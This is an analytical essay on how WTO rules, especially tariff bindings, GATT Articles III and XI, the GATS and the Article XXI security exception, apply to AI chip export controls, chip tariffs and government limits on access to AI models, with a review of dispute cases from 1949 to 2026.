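Most AI hardware has a bound tariff rate of zero because of the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which covers computers, semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and software. Its 82 participants account for 97 percent of world trade in these products (US Trade Representative, *Information Technology*). In 2015 more than 50 members extended zero tariffs to another 201 products, worth over $1.3 trillion a year (WTO, *Information Technology Agreement*). Each participant writes the zero rate into its own WTO schedule, so every WTO member benefits, including those that never joined the agreement.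 Countries outside the agreement have more freedom to raise tariffs, and bound rates on AI-related goods reach 45 percent in some low-income economies.

India tested this promise by joining the original agreement but not the expansion, and later charging duties on mobile phones and other equipment. The European Union, Japan and Taiwan each brought a case. India argued that it had never agreed to remove duties on products that did not exist in 1996, and that its schedule of tariff commitments mistakenly went further than the agreement. In 2023 the panels largely ruled against India, holding that its obligations came from its schedule, regardless of what it had meant to accept in 1996. India appealed the European and Japanese rulings, but the Appellate Body could not hear the appeals.

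This matters for AI because a member's commitments apply to a chip like the Nvidia H200 if the words of its schedule cover it, even though nobody had such a chip in mind in 1996. The United States has bound its duties on semiconductors at zero, so the import tariff it introduced alongside the H200 policy would need an exception.

China has brought its own case against India. It requested consultations in December 2025, with claims under the GATT and the WTO agreements on subsidies and investment measures, according to SUFE's *China initiates dispute regarding Indian measures on solar cells and modules* (2025), a notice carried by a Shanghai university. The complaint covers tariffs on information technology goods and incentives for solar products that China says depend on using Indian parts. India refused the first request for a panel in May 2026. EIN Presswire's *Members consider Chinese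 request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures* reports that India found it strange for a country with more than 80 percent of the solar module supply chain to try to stop others from building one. India's point about concentration is fair economically, but it doesn't affect whether a duty exceeds the bound rate. The WTO agreed on 23 June to set up the panel, as Business Recorder's *WTO body agrees to examine Indian solar tariffs, official says* (2026) reported.

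### Rules that favour domestic suppliers

China's ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres applies inside the country, so the main provision is GATT Article III. A complainant must show that imported and domestic chips are like products, that a law, regulation or requirement affects their purchase or use, and that it treats the imported chips less favourably. The parties would dispute whether a Huawei chip is "like" an Nvidia one. The ban clearly treats imported chips less favourably, and a condition for receiving state money very likely counts as a requirement.

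China's best defence is the exception for goods that government agencies buy for their own use. This covers a ministry that buys chips for its own computers, but it is harder to apply when a company owns the data centre and the state pays part of the cost. In May 2014 the WTO set up a panel on a similar Indian rule requiring solar power developers who sold to the government to use Indian cells. India relied on the exception and lost, because the government was buying electricity, while the rule discriminated against foreign solar cells. Similarly, a Chinese agency that rents computing from a private data centre has not bought the centre's chips.

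A complainant can also use the WTO's subsidy rules, which prohibit outright any subsidy that depends on using domestic goods over imported ones. It must show that the government made a financial contribution, that the recipient benefited, and that the money carried this condition. A grant to a chip factory without the condition is generally lawful unless it causes specified kinds of harm to another member, which is much harder to prove.

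China often brings complaints in this area. LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the WTO agreed to set up a panel on China's case against Indian incentives for batteries and electric vehicles, and the United States appealed a panel report in China's case against American tax credits. China's arguments against India would also work quite well in a case against China's own data-centre ban.

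### Rented computing and access to models

Trade in services has much weaker protection. Apart from most-favoured-nation treatment, the main duties to foreign suppliers, including national treatment, apply only in the sectors that a member has listed. The *2025 World Trade Report* (2025) found that countries had made only modest commitments for AI-intensive services.

Many of those lists follow a 1991 UN classification, which has no entry for running an AI model. The nearest entry is probably data processing. Old entries can cover newer technology, though. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings included distribution over the internet.

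Better lists would not solve the main difficulty with using the GATS against export controls, which is that its commitments protect foreign suppliers who want to enter a market. They do little for foreign customers when a government cuts them off from its domestic suppliers, and the GATS has no general equivalent of the ban on export restrictions in Article XI of the GATT. China could invoke the GATS in 2020 when the United States moved against TikTok and WeChat, because those were Chinese services trying to stay in the American market. The GATS offers little help to a German bank that lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, because the bank was a customer.

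An indirect claim might be possible. Suppose a German software company builds its product on an American model and sells it in the United States. If the US government bars the German company from using the model but lets its American competitors use it, the government arguably treats a foreign supplier worse than domestic ones in a sector that it has opened. No panel has ruled on this, and such a claim would help only foreign firms that sell in the American market.

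Rented computing is better protected when the government controls the hardware. Article XI applies to the remote-access rule, for instance, because chips are goods.

Model weights are harder to classify. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, describes it as unresolved whether generative AI in general counts as a good or a service, and the classification determines which rules apply. The same question arises for a file of weights. The diffusion rule's licence requirement for exporting weights was a restriction under Article XI if the file is a good, but almost nothing in the WTO agreements prevented it if the file is a service. The answer might depend on whether the developer sends the file over a network or ships it on a hard drive. WTO members set up a work programme in 1998 to examine such questions but have not settled them, and *A Turning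 Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) still describes the classification of electronic transmissions as open.

### The lapsed moratorium and the digital agreements

In 1998 WTO members also declared that they would not impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing this moratorium until March 2026. At that month's conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. They could not agree, and the moratorium lapsed. McLoone (2026) reports in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* that the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, met in October and again did not decide on it.

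The lapse of the moratorium is a limited loss. The moratorium was a political declaration, so members could not enforce it through WTO dispute settlement. They also never agreed whether it covered only the signal or also the content, which is where the value lies. As Jose notes, no member has imposed a customs duty on electronic transmissions, probably in large part because nobody has worked out how customs would value a download or establish its origin. The lapse makes it easier for a government to tax foreign AI models at the border, but it doesn't affect export controls because the moratorium never covered bans.

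Since May 2026, a smaller group of 23 members has promised not to impose these duties on one another. A group of 67 has gone further with an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which contains a permanent ban on such duties among its parties. Its legal status is in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that India and Pakistan object to the agreement's use of WTO institutions without the consent of all members, and that the United States insists it is not a WTO agreement. The agreement omits source code because the negotiators could not agree on it.

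Other digital trade agreements do have binding rules on source code. In their 2020 agreement, the United States, Mexico and Canada promised not to demand a program's source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of allowing its sale. This would stop a government from making an AI developer hand over its code to enter its market, though regulators and courts may still ask for the code in a particular investigation. The promise may not cover weights, because a computer produces them in training and nobody writes them. The agreement also forbids the three countries from discriminating against each other's "digital products", whether these are goods or services, which avoids the classification problem for imports.

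The provisions that mention AI are weaker. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and South Korea later joined, the parties agree to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI. A government that tries and fails has still complied, and the agreement does not commit the parties to keep chips or models available to each other.

More recent American deals are more binding, but mostly on the trading partners. Jose cites an analysis of agreements with nine partners, which found that the United States had obtained digital commitments by threatening tariffs on other goods, without opening its own market in return. Some of these commitments protect American digital products from discrimination, so they may restrain protectionism against American AI, but they do not oblige the United States to keep supplying it.

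### Four measures compared

The table applies these obligations to four measures, ignoring all security exceptions. The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cut off more countries than any of the other measures, but it has the least treaty law against it.

| Obligation | US licence for chips to Malaysia | US tariff on advanced chips | China's ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres | US order on access to Anthropic's models |
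|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article I (equal treatment) | Strong claim, but no ruling yet | No claim if chips from all countries pay the same | Weak claim, since all foreign chips are excluded | Weak claim, since all foreign countries lost access |
| Article II (tariff bindings) | Not relevant | Likely breach, since the bound rate is zero | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Article III (national treatment) | Not relevant | Not relevant | Likely breach, unless an agency buys the chips for its own use | Not relevant |
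| Article X (publication and administration) | Possible claim about how officials handle applications | Little to complain of if published | Possible breach, if the guidance remains unpublished | Doubtful, since the order addressed one company |
| Article XI (quantitative restrictions) | Likely breach, since officials may refuse | No breach, since a tariff is a duty | Possible breach, if customs also stops the chips | Applies only if access to a model is a good, which is unlikely |
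| Subsidy rules | Not relevant | Not relevant | Likely breach, if funding depends on using Chinese chips | Not relevant |
| GATS | Little help, since chips are goods | Little help, since chips are goods | Little help, since chips are goods | Roundabout claim for foreign firms selling in the US |
| **Does the government need an exception?** | Probably | Almost certainly | Probably | Probably not |

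## Testing the national security exception

Three of those four measures probably need an exception, most obviously the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. An adviser has to work out what it permits and who decides whether a government has met its conditions.

### What Article XXI permits

Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would be contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) is the part that excuses trade restrictions. It allows "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but the action must also fall under one of three headings:

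- (i) it relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or to the materials from which they come;
- (ii) it relates to trade in weapons, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- (iii) the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (c) excuses actions that carry out a member's duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace, such as sanctions ordered by the Security Council. It does not help justify chip controls aimed at China, because China can veto any Security Council order imposing them.

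A government that restricts trade in AI must therefore rely on military supply or on an emergency. Military supply has the advantage that a government can invoke it in peacetime.

Other WTO agreements contain close copies of Article XXI, which *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) sets side by side. Article 73 of the intellectual property agreement (TRIPS) repeats the GATT wording. Article XIV bis of the GATS covers services that provision a military establishment, and also requires members to tell the WTO about their security measures as fully as possible. If the US order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had broken a GATS commitment, the government would have needed an emergency to justify it, since the military heading would have been little use for an order that also cut off civilian customers.

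### Who decides

Lawyers call an exception self-judging if only the state that invokes it may decide whether it applies. The United States maintains that Article XXI is self-judging. The dispute is over how much of the article the words "which it considers" apply to. They may apply only to "necessary", so that each state judges what its protection requires, or also to "essential security interests", so that each state also decides what those interests are. The United States takes the widest reading, in which the words apply to the three headings as well and a state decides for itself whether there is an emergency.

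The American reading has a good deal in its favour. Article XX, the GATT's list of general exceptions for matters such as public health, uses the word "necessary" without adding "which it considers", so the drafters evidently wanted to give governments more discretion over security. A panel consists of three trade experts who have no intelligence service, and paragraph (a) lets the government withhold the decisive evidence from them. If they misjudged a threat, they might never find out. A government that believes its safety is at stake will probably keep its measure whatever the panel rules, and then the ruling damages the WTO without freeing any trade. On the American view, the injured country could still bring a "non-violation" complaint, which seeks compensation for benefits the measure has taken away without alleging a breach.

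The main objection is that the three headings would be redundant if a state could declare anything it liked to be military supply. The drafters might as well have stopped at "essential security interests". Such a power would also make the treaty's obligations barely binding, since a government could escape them just by saying so. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article by Davies and others, likewise finds no support for the American position in the treaty text.

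The drafting history also counts against the United States. In 1947 its negotiators argued among themselves about how much freedom the exception should give countries. Those who feared that other countries would abuse it won a vote, and that July the United States proposed a text that listed the permitted circumstances. When the Dutch delegate asked what "essential security interests" meant, an American replied that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun". He wanted to allow for real security needs without letting countries use security as a pretext for protecting their industries.

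The exception is probably best read as letting a panel check whether a measure falls under one of its headings, while the state judges whether the measure is necessary. This is a smaller defeat for the United States than it sounds, because much depends on how closely a panel checks.

### The rulings from 1949 to 2022

In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States required licences for exports to some countries, mainly in Eastern Europe, and not to others. It argued that the exception covered war material, but the Americans were restricting anything with "war potential", which could be almost anything. The United States replied that its list was specific and that officials examined each application. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) describes one of the American examples. An exporter had declared a shipment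 of ball bearings as parts for farm machinery, but experts concluded from their size and precision that they were meant for aircraft or other military uses. The United States refused to name the most strategic goods on its list, saying this would harm its security.

The GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. The vote showed that governments would tolerate a licensing system aimed at a rival bloc, but it did little to clarify the law. The members gave no reasoned interpretation of Article XXI, and many of those voting were friends of the United States at the start of the Cold War. Both sides of the debate over whether the exception is self-judging can cite the case, because the United States suggested that the exporting country only had to be satisfied about a shipment's purpose, but also explained how it had satisfied itself.

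*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO panel report to interpret Article XXI. After relations with Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods travelling across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus, and some goods could not cross Russia at all. Ukraine said the restrictions broke the GATT's rule on freedom of transit. Seventeen other members, including the United States, China and the European Union, joined the case as third parties.

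Russia did not defend the restrictions under the ordinary rules. It said the panel had no jurisdiction once a member invoked Article XXI. When pressed to describe the emergency, its representative posed a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, then referred the panel to a paragraph on Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine from a report by Ukraine itself.

The panel rejected Russia's argument on jurisdiction and set out a test that combines objective conditions, good faith and plausibility. Under this test, a panel decides for itself whether a measure falls under one of the exception's headings. The panel in Russia's case defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they give rise to military or public order interests.

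Good faith limits what a state can call an essential security interest. The state may generally choose its own interests, but it may not relabel trade interests as security, and it must describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more the state has to explain. The measure must also be plausible, meaning that it is related closely enough to the emergency that it could be meant to protect those interests. If the measure meets both requirements, the state alone judges whether it is necessary.

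Russia passed the test. The panel accepted its evasive account as "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine both welcomed the report, and neither appealed. Some scholars thought the panel too lenient. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) argue in *Separating the Political from the Economic* that the panel's reasoning on plausibility was circular and that the economics of the transit bans warranted a stricter assessment.

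A dispute decided a year later showed that, under the plausibility test, a real emergency does not excuse every measure a government takes during it. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism, and then declined to prosecute a Saudi broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari network's programmes on a large scale. It also made it hard for Qataris to hire Saudi lawyers to defend their rights. The panel in *Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) agreed that there was an emergency and excused the obstacles to hiring lawyers, which fitted a policy of ending contact with Qatar. It did not excuse the failure to prosecute, because letting a pirate operate had no plausible connection to protecting Saudis from terrorism.

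In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States in two sets of cases. In one, China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged US tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the United States defended as protection for industries that its armed forces need. The panels found no emergency in international relations. Jaffe reports that general concerns about military supply were not enough to establish one, even combined with a wish to secure metal for critical infrastructure. The tariffs rested on Section 232, the law behind the US government's plans for chip tariffs, so the steel rulings are the closest precedent for a complaint about chip tariffs.

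In the other case, the United States had required goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China" because Beijing had curtailed Hong Kong's freedoms. The panel accepted that the concern was serious but said that an emergency had to be of the utmost gravity, meaning a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states or other participants in international relations. This seems stricter than the "heightened tension" of 2019. The panel also remarked that the headings for nuclear materials and military supply describe areas of action and, unlike the emergency heading, do not specify how grave a situation must be.

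The United States rejected both results. According to the US Trade Representative's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2023), it would not "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels". It objected that the panels would let a country act only after the damage was done, but deterrence requires acting earlier. This is a fair criticism of the "near-breakdown" standard but a weaker argument against any panel review, since a panel could apply a more lenient standard and still check the facts. The United States appealed, knowing that the Appellate Body could not hear appeals, and said it would ask WTO members to adopt an official interpretation of Article XXI.

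As a result, the 2019 report is the only one of the WTO rulings that members have adopted. The later ones show how panels are likely to reason, but a future panel could depart from them.

### China's complaint against the US chip controls

On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, China asked the United States for consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute, over the chip controls of that October. The case is known as DS615. The US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists claims under four agreements. Besides the GATT claims about equal treatment, publication and export restrictions, China argued that the controls

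- restricted exports in a way that also broke the WTO's agreement on investment measures;
- stopped patent owners from selling or licensing their patents, contrary to TRIPS;
- applied to the work of American citizens and firms in China's chip industry in an unreasonable way, contrary to the GATS.

China's underlying charge was that the United States was using security as a cover for keeping its technological lead. It quoted the US export control statute, which names US "leadership" in science, technology and manufacturing as an aim. It also said that the US control list had about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements, and that a trader might need 29 steps to work out its obligations.

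In January 2023 the United States agreed to consultations but said that national security was a political matter that WTO dispute settlement could not review or resolve. Russia and Taiwan both asked to join the consultations. The United States rejected Russia's request, citing the invasion of Ukraine, and accepted Taiwan's. In its reply to Taiwan, the US Trade Representative (2023) noted that Taiwan had pointed to its 26 percent share of the world's semiconductor revenue in its letter.

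China revised its complaint in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and January 2025, as the United States expanded its controls. The January 2025 addition followed controls that the United States announced in December 2024. China objected that exporters to other countries could expect approval under the new rules, and that Chinese-owned companies needed licences wherever they were.

China could have requested a panel after consultations failed to settle the dispute, but it never did, and outsiders can only guess why. A win would have had little practical effect while the United States could appeal. China may also have wanted to avoid a ruling that narrowed the exception, because it would need the same exception to defend its own December 2024 ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A ruling that ordinary rivalry is not an emergency, or that a government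 must show a military purpose for each shipment, would apply to restrictions on gallium as well as chips.

Jaffe considers the question of breach a close call, and he thinks the security defence is somewhere between a close call and likely to succeed. He thinks a panel would probably decide whether there was a breach before turning to the exception, as every panel since 2019 has done. He expects the United States to meet the good faith requirement, because no panel has yet rejected a government's claim that its stated interest was an essential security interest, and American officials have repeatedly tied the controls to China's military modernisation. The remaining question is whether the controls fall under one of the exception's headings.

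### Are AI chips military supply?

A chip designed for a missile is clearly military. AI chips like the H200 are harder to classify because they are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, so a bank and an army can buy the same chip.

The United States would stress the word "indirectly". During the drafting in 1947, the Australian delegate asked about iron ore that was sold to ordinary smelters but ended up with another country's armed forces. The United States answered that the exception applied if the exporting country was satisfied that the purpose was to supply a military establishment, "immediately or ultimately". An AI chip could take a similar route, from a commercial buyer in Shanghai to a military laboratory. China has had an official policy of civil–military fusion, which encourages private companies to supply the People's Liberation Army, so a civilian customer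 is less reassuring there than elsewhere. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls.

China would stress the word "purpose", since Article XXI refers to trade carried on to supply an army, not to all goods that an army could use. The 1947 talks also help China. Australia proposed an exception for measures that a member considered necessary to its long-term plans for defence or security. The American delegate objected that one could restrict "almost anything in the world" on that ground, and the proposal failed. An argument that Chinese AI must not advance because it may one day strengthen the Chinese army looks rather like the Australian proposal.

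Svetlicinii and Su derive a "purpose test" from this history and apply it in two stages. To put an item on its control list, a government needs evidence that the item has a possible military use. To refuse a licence, it must already have grounds, when it refuses, for believing that the particular shipment would directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.

AI chips easily pass the test at the listing stage. Whether they pass at the licensing stage depends on how officials handle applications, and US policy on this changed in January 2026. Until then, a presumption of denial applied to H200 sales to China whether the buyer was a hospital or an arms maker, which is hard to reconcile with a test about particular shipments. The case-by-case review that replaced it, with checks on the buyer's customers, fits the test much better. The cap on sales to China at half of US sales does not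 fit at all, because it applies regardless of who the buyers are.

Jaffe is more favourable to the United States. He thinks a ban on commercial chips would likely qualify for the exception because the Chinese military has been acquiring them. Those acquisitions show only that some of the trade supplies the military, and whether that justifies stopping all of it depends on how well officials can distinguish military buyers from civilian ones. If the Chinese military can buy through any company, a broad ban may be the only kind that works. Jaffe also cites a proposed test that would weigh how likely an item is to reach a military establishment, its military sensitivity, its range of uses, and the degree of military tension. That test would suit the United States better than a strict test of purpose, but no panel has adopted either.

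The controls on remote access are also difficult to fit within the exception. A Chinese firm that rents computing power in Johor, Malaysia, receives no goods, and the chips stay with a Malaysian operator. To call this military supply, the United States would have to show that sending chips to the operator supplies a Chinese military establishment because the operator's customer may be working for it. The word "indirectly" may cover this, but each extra link weakens the connection. The 2019 panel said that "relating to" requires a close and genuine relationship between the measure and its aim.

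The military heading also doesn't cover some of the dangers that governments associate with AI. The United States has justified its chip controls partly by citing surveillance and repression in China, which the heading covers only if the armed forces are responsible. According to Svetlicinii and Su, the same condition applies to cyberattacks.

In practice, proof may matter more than any of these definitions. The evidence that a buyer works for an army is likely to be secret, and paragraph (a) lets the government withhold it. Panels have relied on public information instead. Svetlicinii and Su fear that a panel would accept proof that a chip could have military uses instead of proof that the trade had a military purpose. The purpose test would then constrain governments very little, since almost any advanced chip could have military uses.

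### Is rivalry an emergency?

The United States could also argue that its relations with China amount to an emergency. The 2019 panel's definition includes latent armed conflict and heightened tension, and both countries' armed forces are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. In 1947, the American delegate's main example of an emergency was the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it was not yet fighting but strictly controlled its exports and imports. A trade law blog post, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), argued that the United States already faced an emergency in the panel's sense, but acknowledged that this might be a minority view.

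However, the United States in 1940 faced a war that had already begun in Europe, whereas the rivalry with China has lasted for years and both governments expect it to continue. The 2019 panel quoted a dictionary that defines an emergency as something that arises unexpectedly and requires urgent action. That definition fits poorly with controls that have been in force since 2022 and have no expiry date. The "near-breakdown" standard of 2022 is even harder to meet, because the two countries trade on a large scale, their presidents meet, and in 2026 Washington was willing to license H200 sales to China for a 25 percent fee.

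Rivals often trade until the day they fight, as Germany and Britain did in 1914, so a defender of the controls could argue that continued trade doesn't rule out an emergency. But this reasoning would make any serious rivalry an emergency for as long as it lasted, and the emergency category would no longer separate unusual times from normal ones. The emergency argument is weaker for the United States than the military supply argument, and Jaffe advises it to plead both.

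The United States may be reluctant to argue its case under a specific heading of the security exception. In the Hong Kong case it at first refused to say which heading it relied on, because it held that the whole article was self-judging. When the panel insisted that it choose, it said that its evidence related "most naturally" to an emergency, and it lost on that heading. Maintaining that no panel may examine its reasons makes it harder for the United States to present the reasons that might win.

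China's measures are harder to defend under the exception. Its ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres covers civilian projects, so it is hard to describe as a restriction on military supply. Beijing would also find it no easier than Washington to prove an emergency. In the Russian case, China argued that panels can review the use of the exception and that members must use it in good faith, so it would have difficulty arguing that panels cannot review its own ban.

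### South Korea's complaint against Japan

The case most similar to DS615 is South Korea's complaint about Japan's licensing of three chipmaking materials. Japan said its policy complied with WTO rules but never answered the complaint in writing, so the public record does not show which part of the exception it would have used. Some scholars suggested paragraph (c), because a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires states to control materials for weapons of mass destruction.

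South Korea withdrew the case as relations between the two governments improved, but the controls had already done some damage. A study that Jaffe cites found that they sharply reduced trade in the affected chemicals between the two countries, while both traded more with the United States. South Korean exports of chipmaking equipment to China also rose, which the researchers thought was consistent with Korean firms moving some production there.

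Japan's measures would have been hard to justify under the emergency heading, because two democracies protected by the same ally can hardly be described as close to a breakdown in relations. The dispute ended through diplomacy, and DS615 may end the same way.

### When economic strength counts as security

On 2 April 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over the US trade deficit and announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. His order said that persistent deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing and made the defence industry dependent on foreign suppliers. When China complained to the WTO, the United States relied on the security exception.

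The defence is very weak by the standards of the earlier rulings. A trade deficit is an economic difference, and the 2019 panel said such differences are not enough by themselves. Plausibility is another problem, because the tariffs also hit countries such as Australia, with which the United States had a trade surplus. The defence succeeds only if Article XXI is wholly self-judging, in which case it would succeed for any tariff.

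If economic strength is itself a security interest, the exception covers steel, cars and cloud computing as readily as missiles, because every industry contributes something to a country's strength. A government can then protect any of them without breaking its treaty commitments. The view has some basis, since armies need factories and a country that cannot get gallium may be unable to build radars. It is also not confined to one party. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called leadership in computing technologies, including AI, a "national security imperative" in 2022.

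Governments will trust trade commitments less if their partners use the security exception to escape them. Suppose Malaysia cuts its tariffs in return for a promise of reliable access to chips, and its supplier then cites economic security and stops the sales. Malaysia has already given up its leverage, so next time it will offer less or ask for something the supplier cannot take back. It may also invoke the exception itself. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, governments limited the damage for about seventy years by using the exception only for narrow purposes and in exceptional circumstances. That restraint is weakening. Svetlicinii and Su cite a 2023 WTO report in which members gave Article XXI as the reason for 108, or 15 percent, of the quantitative restrictions they had notified. Many of those may be proper controls on weapons, so the figure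 does not measure abuse.

Newer agreements often give governments more freedom than the GATT does. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, whose members include China and Japan, largely keeps the GATT's list of circumstances that justify a security exception. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada and the trans-Pacific pact known as the CPTPP both drop the list. They allow a party to apply whatever measures "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, without requiring a link to military supply or an emergency. A country challenging a chip control under either agreement could still accuse the other side of bad faith, but it could not argue that the control falls outside the listed circumstances.

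## What happens when a state breaks the rules

If a government's measure breaks WTO rules and no valid exception applies, the WTO can tell the government to bring the measure into line. It cannot fine the government or strike down its laws, but if the government refuses to comply, it can let the complainant withdraw trade concessions of equal value. Getting that far takes years, and since December 2019 a losing government has been able to halt the process before the ruling becomes binding.

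### The stages of a WTO case

A case begins when the complaining government requests consultations. If the talks have not settled the dispute after 60 days, it may ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all WTO members sit, for a panel. The other side can block the first request. The United States did so on 24 November 2026, when Brazil requested a panel on additional US duties of 25 and 12.5 percent, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If the complainant asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including the complainant, opposes it.

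The panel reads written arguments, usually holds two hearings and publishes a report, which either side may appeal on points of law. After any appeal, the Dispute Settlement Body adopts the reports almost automatically, which makes the ruling binding. The losing government then gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply. The two sides can agree on its length; otherwise, an arbitrator sets it.

A complainant that is still dissatisfied after the deadline can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the other country's goods. If the two sides dispute the amount, an arbitrator sets it at the value of the trade lost to the breach. Third World Network, a research group based in Malaysia, reported that the European Union asked for permission to impose countermeasures on the United States over its duties on Spanish olives, in line with an arbitrator's decision, but then took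 the request off the agenda.

The WTO's rules set a time limit or guideline for most stages of a dispute, but cases often overrun. The table compares the rules with the timeline of a complaint about China's exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. The dates come from USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*.

| Stage | Limit or guideline in the rules | Rare earths case |
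|---|---|---|
| Consultations, up to the request for a panel | 60 days | 3½ months |
| Panel, from its establishment to its report | 9 months | 20 months |
| Appeal | 90 days at most | 4 months |
| Time to comply | 15 months | 8 months |
| Arbitration on the amount of retaliation | 60 days | Not needed |

From the complaint to the deadline for compliance, the case took three years and seven weeks.

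Retaliation is a poor remedy for an export control. A country that complained because it could not buy American AI chips may win the right to put tariffs on American whisky, which gets it no chips and makes whisky more expensive for its own people. Retaliation also works badly for small countries, because their markets matter little to a large exporter.

### Losses that nobody repays

A government that complies with a WTO ruling by the deadline owes nothing for the harm it did before then, and retaliation covers only the harm that continues after the deadline.

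Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a control blocks $10 billion of trade a year and that three and a half years pass between its adoption and the deadline. By then it has blocked 10 × 3.5 = $35 billion of trade, for which nobody has a remedy. If the government lifts the control on the last day, it has kept every promise that the WTO can enforce. If it refuses, the complainant may retaliate by up to $10 billion a year from then on. (Blocked trade is not the same as loss, which may be smaller if the seller finds other customers or larger if a factory has to stop work.)

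Wu (2017) argues in *China's Export Restrictions and the Limits of WTO Law* that this gap explains why China kept restricting raw material exports after losing cases over them. A few years of cheap, plentiful minerals at home could establish a new manufacturing industry, and the rulings came too late to undo that. Restrictions like these hurt the mines, which lose foreign customers, but China could accept that because the state owned several of the mining companies. The United States has a harder time restricting chip exports because its controls reduce Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia can lobby against them.

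The delay matters even more in AI because newer chips overtake the best ones within a few years. A complaint about a leading chip might take so long that few buyers would still want the chip by the deadline.

The WTO's members could change this rule by agreement. A few panels under the old GATT ordered governments to refund duties they had collected illegally, all in disputes over measures such as anti-dumping duties. The major powers opposed wider remedies and blocked the adoption of those panels' reports. Wu thought reform was unlikely.

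### The rare earths case

China's rare earths restrictions are the best example of an export restriction that ended after a WTO ruling. China had about 37 percent of the world's deposits but more than 95 percent of production in 2010, according to *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*, a 2014 note by Markus Wagner for the American Society of International Law. China cut its export quota from 65,580 tonnes in 2005 to 30,259 tonnes in 2010, and the number of licensed exporters from 59 in 2006 to 31 in 2011. In September 2010, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, newspapers reported that China had stopped all rare earth shipments to Japan, which China denied.

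On 13 March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan each filed a complaint against China. The American complaint covered more than 30 measures, some of them unpublished, that restricted exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. They included quotas, export duties and minimum export prices. According to Third World Network, the US government said the restrictions made American manufacturers pay up to three times as much as their Chinese competitors for the same material.

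China did not dispute that the quotas broke Article XI. It defended them as conservation of a scarce resource, which Article XX allows if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. The panel found no matching limits for Chinese buyers and concluded that the quotas were designed to reserve material for Chinese manufacturers.

When China joined the WTO, it promised to give up most export duties, and these duties broke that promise. China argued that its duties reduced pollution from mining. The panel held that Article XX did not apply to that promise, though one panellist disagreed. It added that the argument would have failed anyway, because the duties raised prices abroad but not in China, so they did not discourage Chinese buyers. The panel reported in March 2014, and the Appellate Body upheld the main findings that August. China scrapped the quotas in January 2015,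 four months before its deadline, and the duties in May.

The ruling was only partly responsible. By the time the panel reported, other countries had begun to reopen or develop mines, and prices had fallen far below their 2011 peak. China told the panel that exporters had not filled the 2012 quota. If so, the quota was no longer limiting total exports, and removing it allowed few additional exports.

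Manufacturers had adapted too. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, an economic study of the 2010 restrictions, finds that such restrictions can prompt foreign industries to adapt their technology so much that they end up better off. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, also stress how much market adjustment reduced the harm to China's customers.

Still, market forces do not fully explain why China dropped the quotas. It kept them through 2013 and 2014, when they apparently had little effect, and dropped them within months of losing the appeal, so the ruling probably determined the timing. The ruling probably mattered more for the duties, which raised foreign buyers' costs however much China exported.

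The fall in prices also drove out some of the new competitors. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened after China imposed its restrictions, then closed in 2015 for commercial reasons, and its owner went bankrupt. Lynas, an Australian company with Japanese investors, survived. With its help, Japan cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 percent in 2010 to between 60 and 70 percent by late 2025. A country that fears further restrictions may get more lasting protection from a second supplier than from a favourable ruling.

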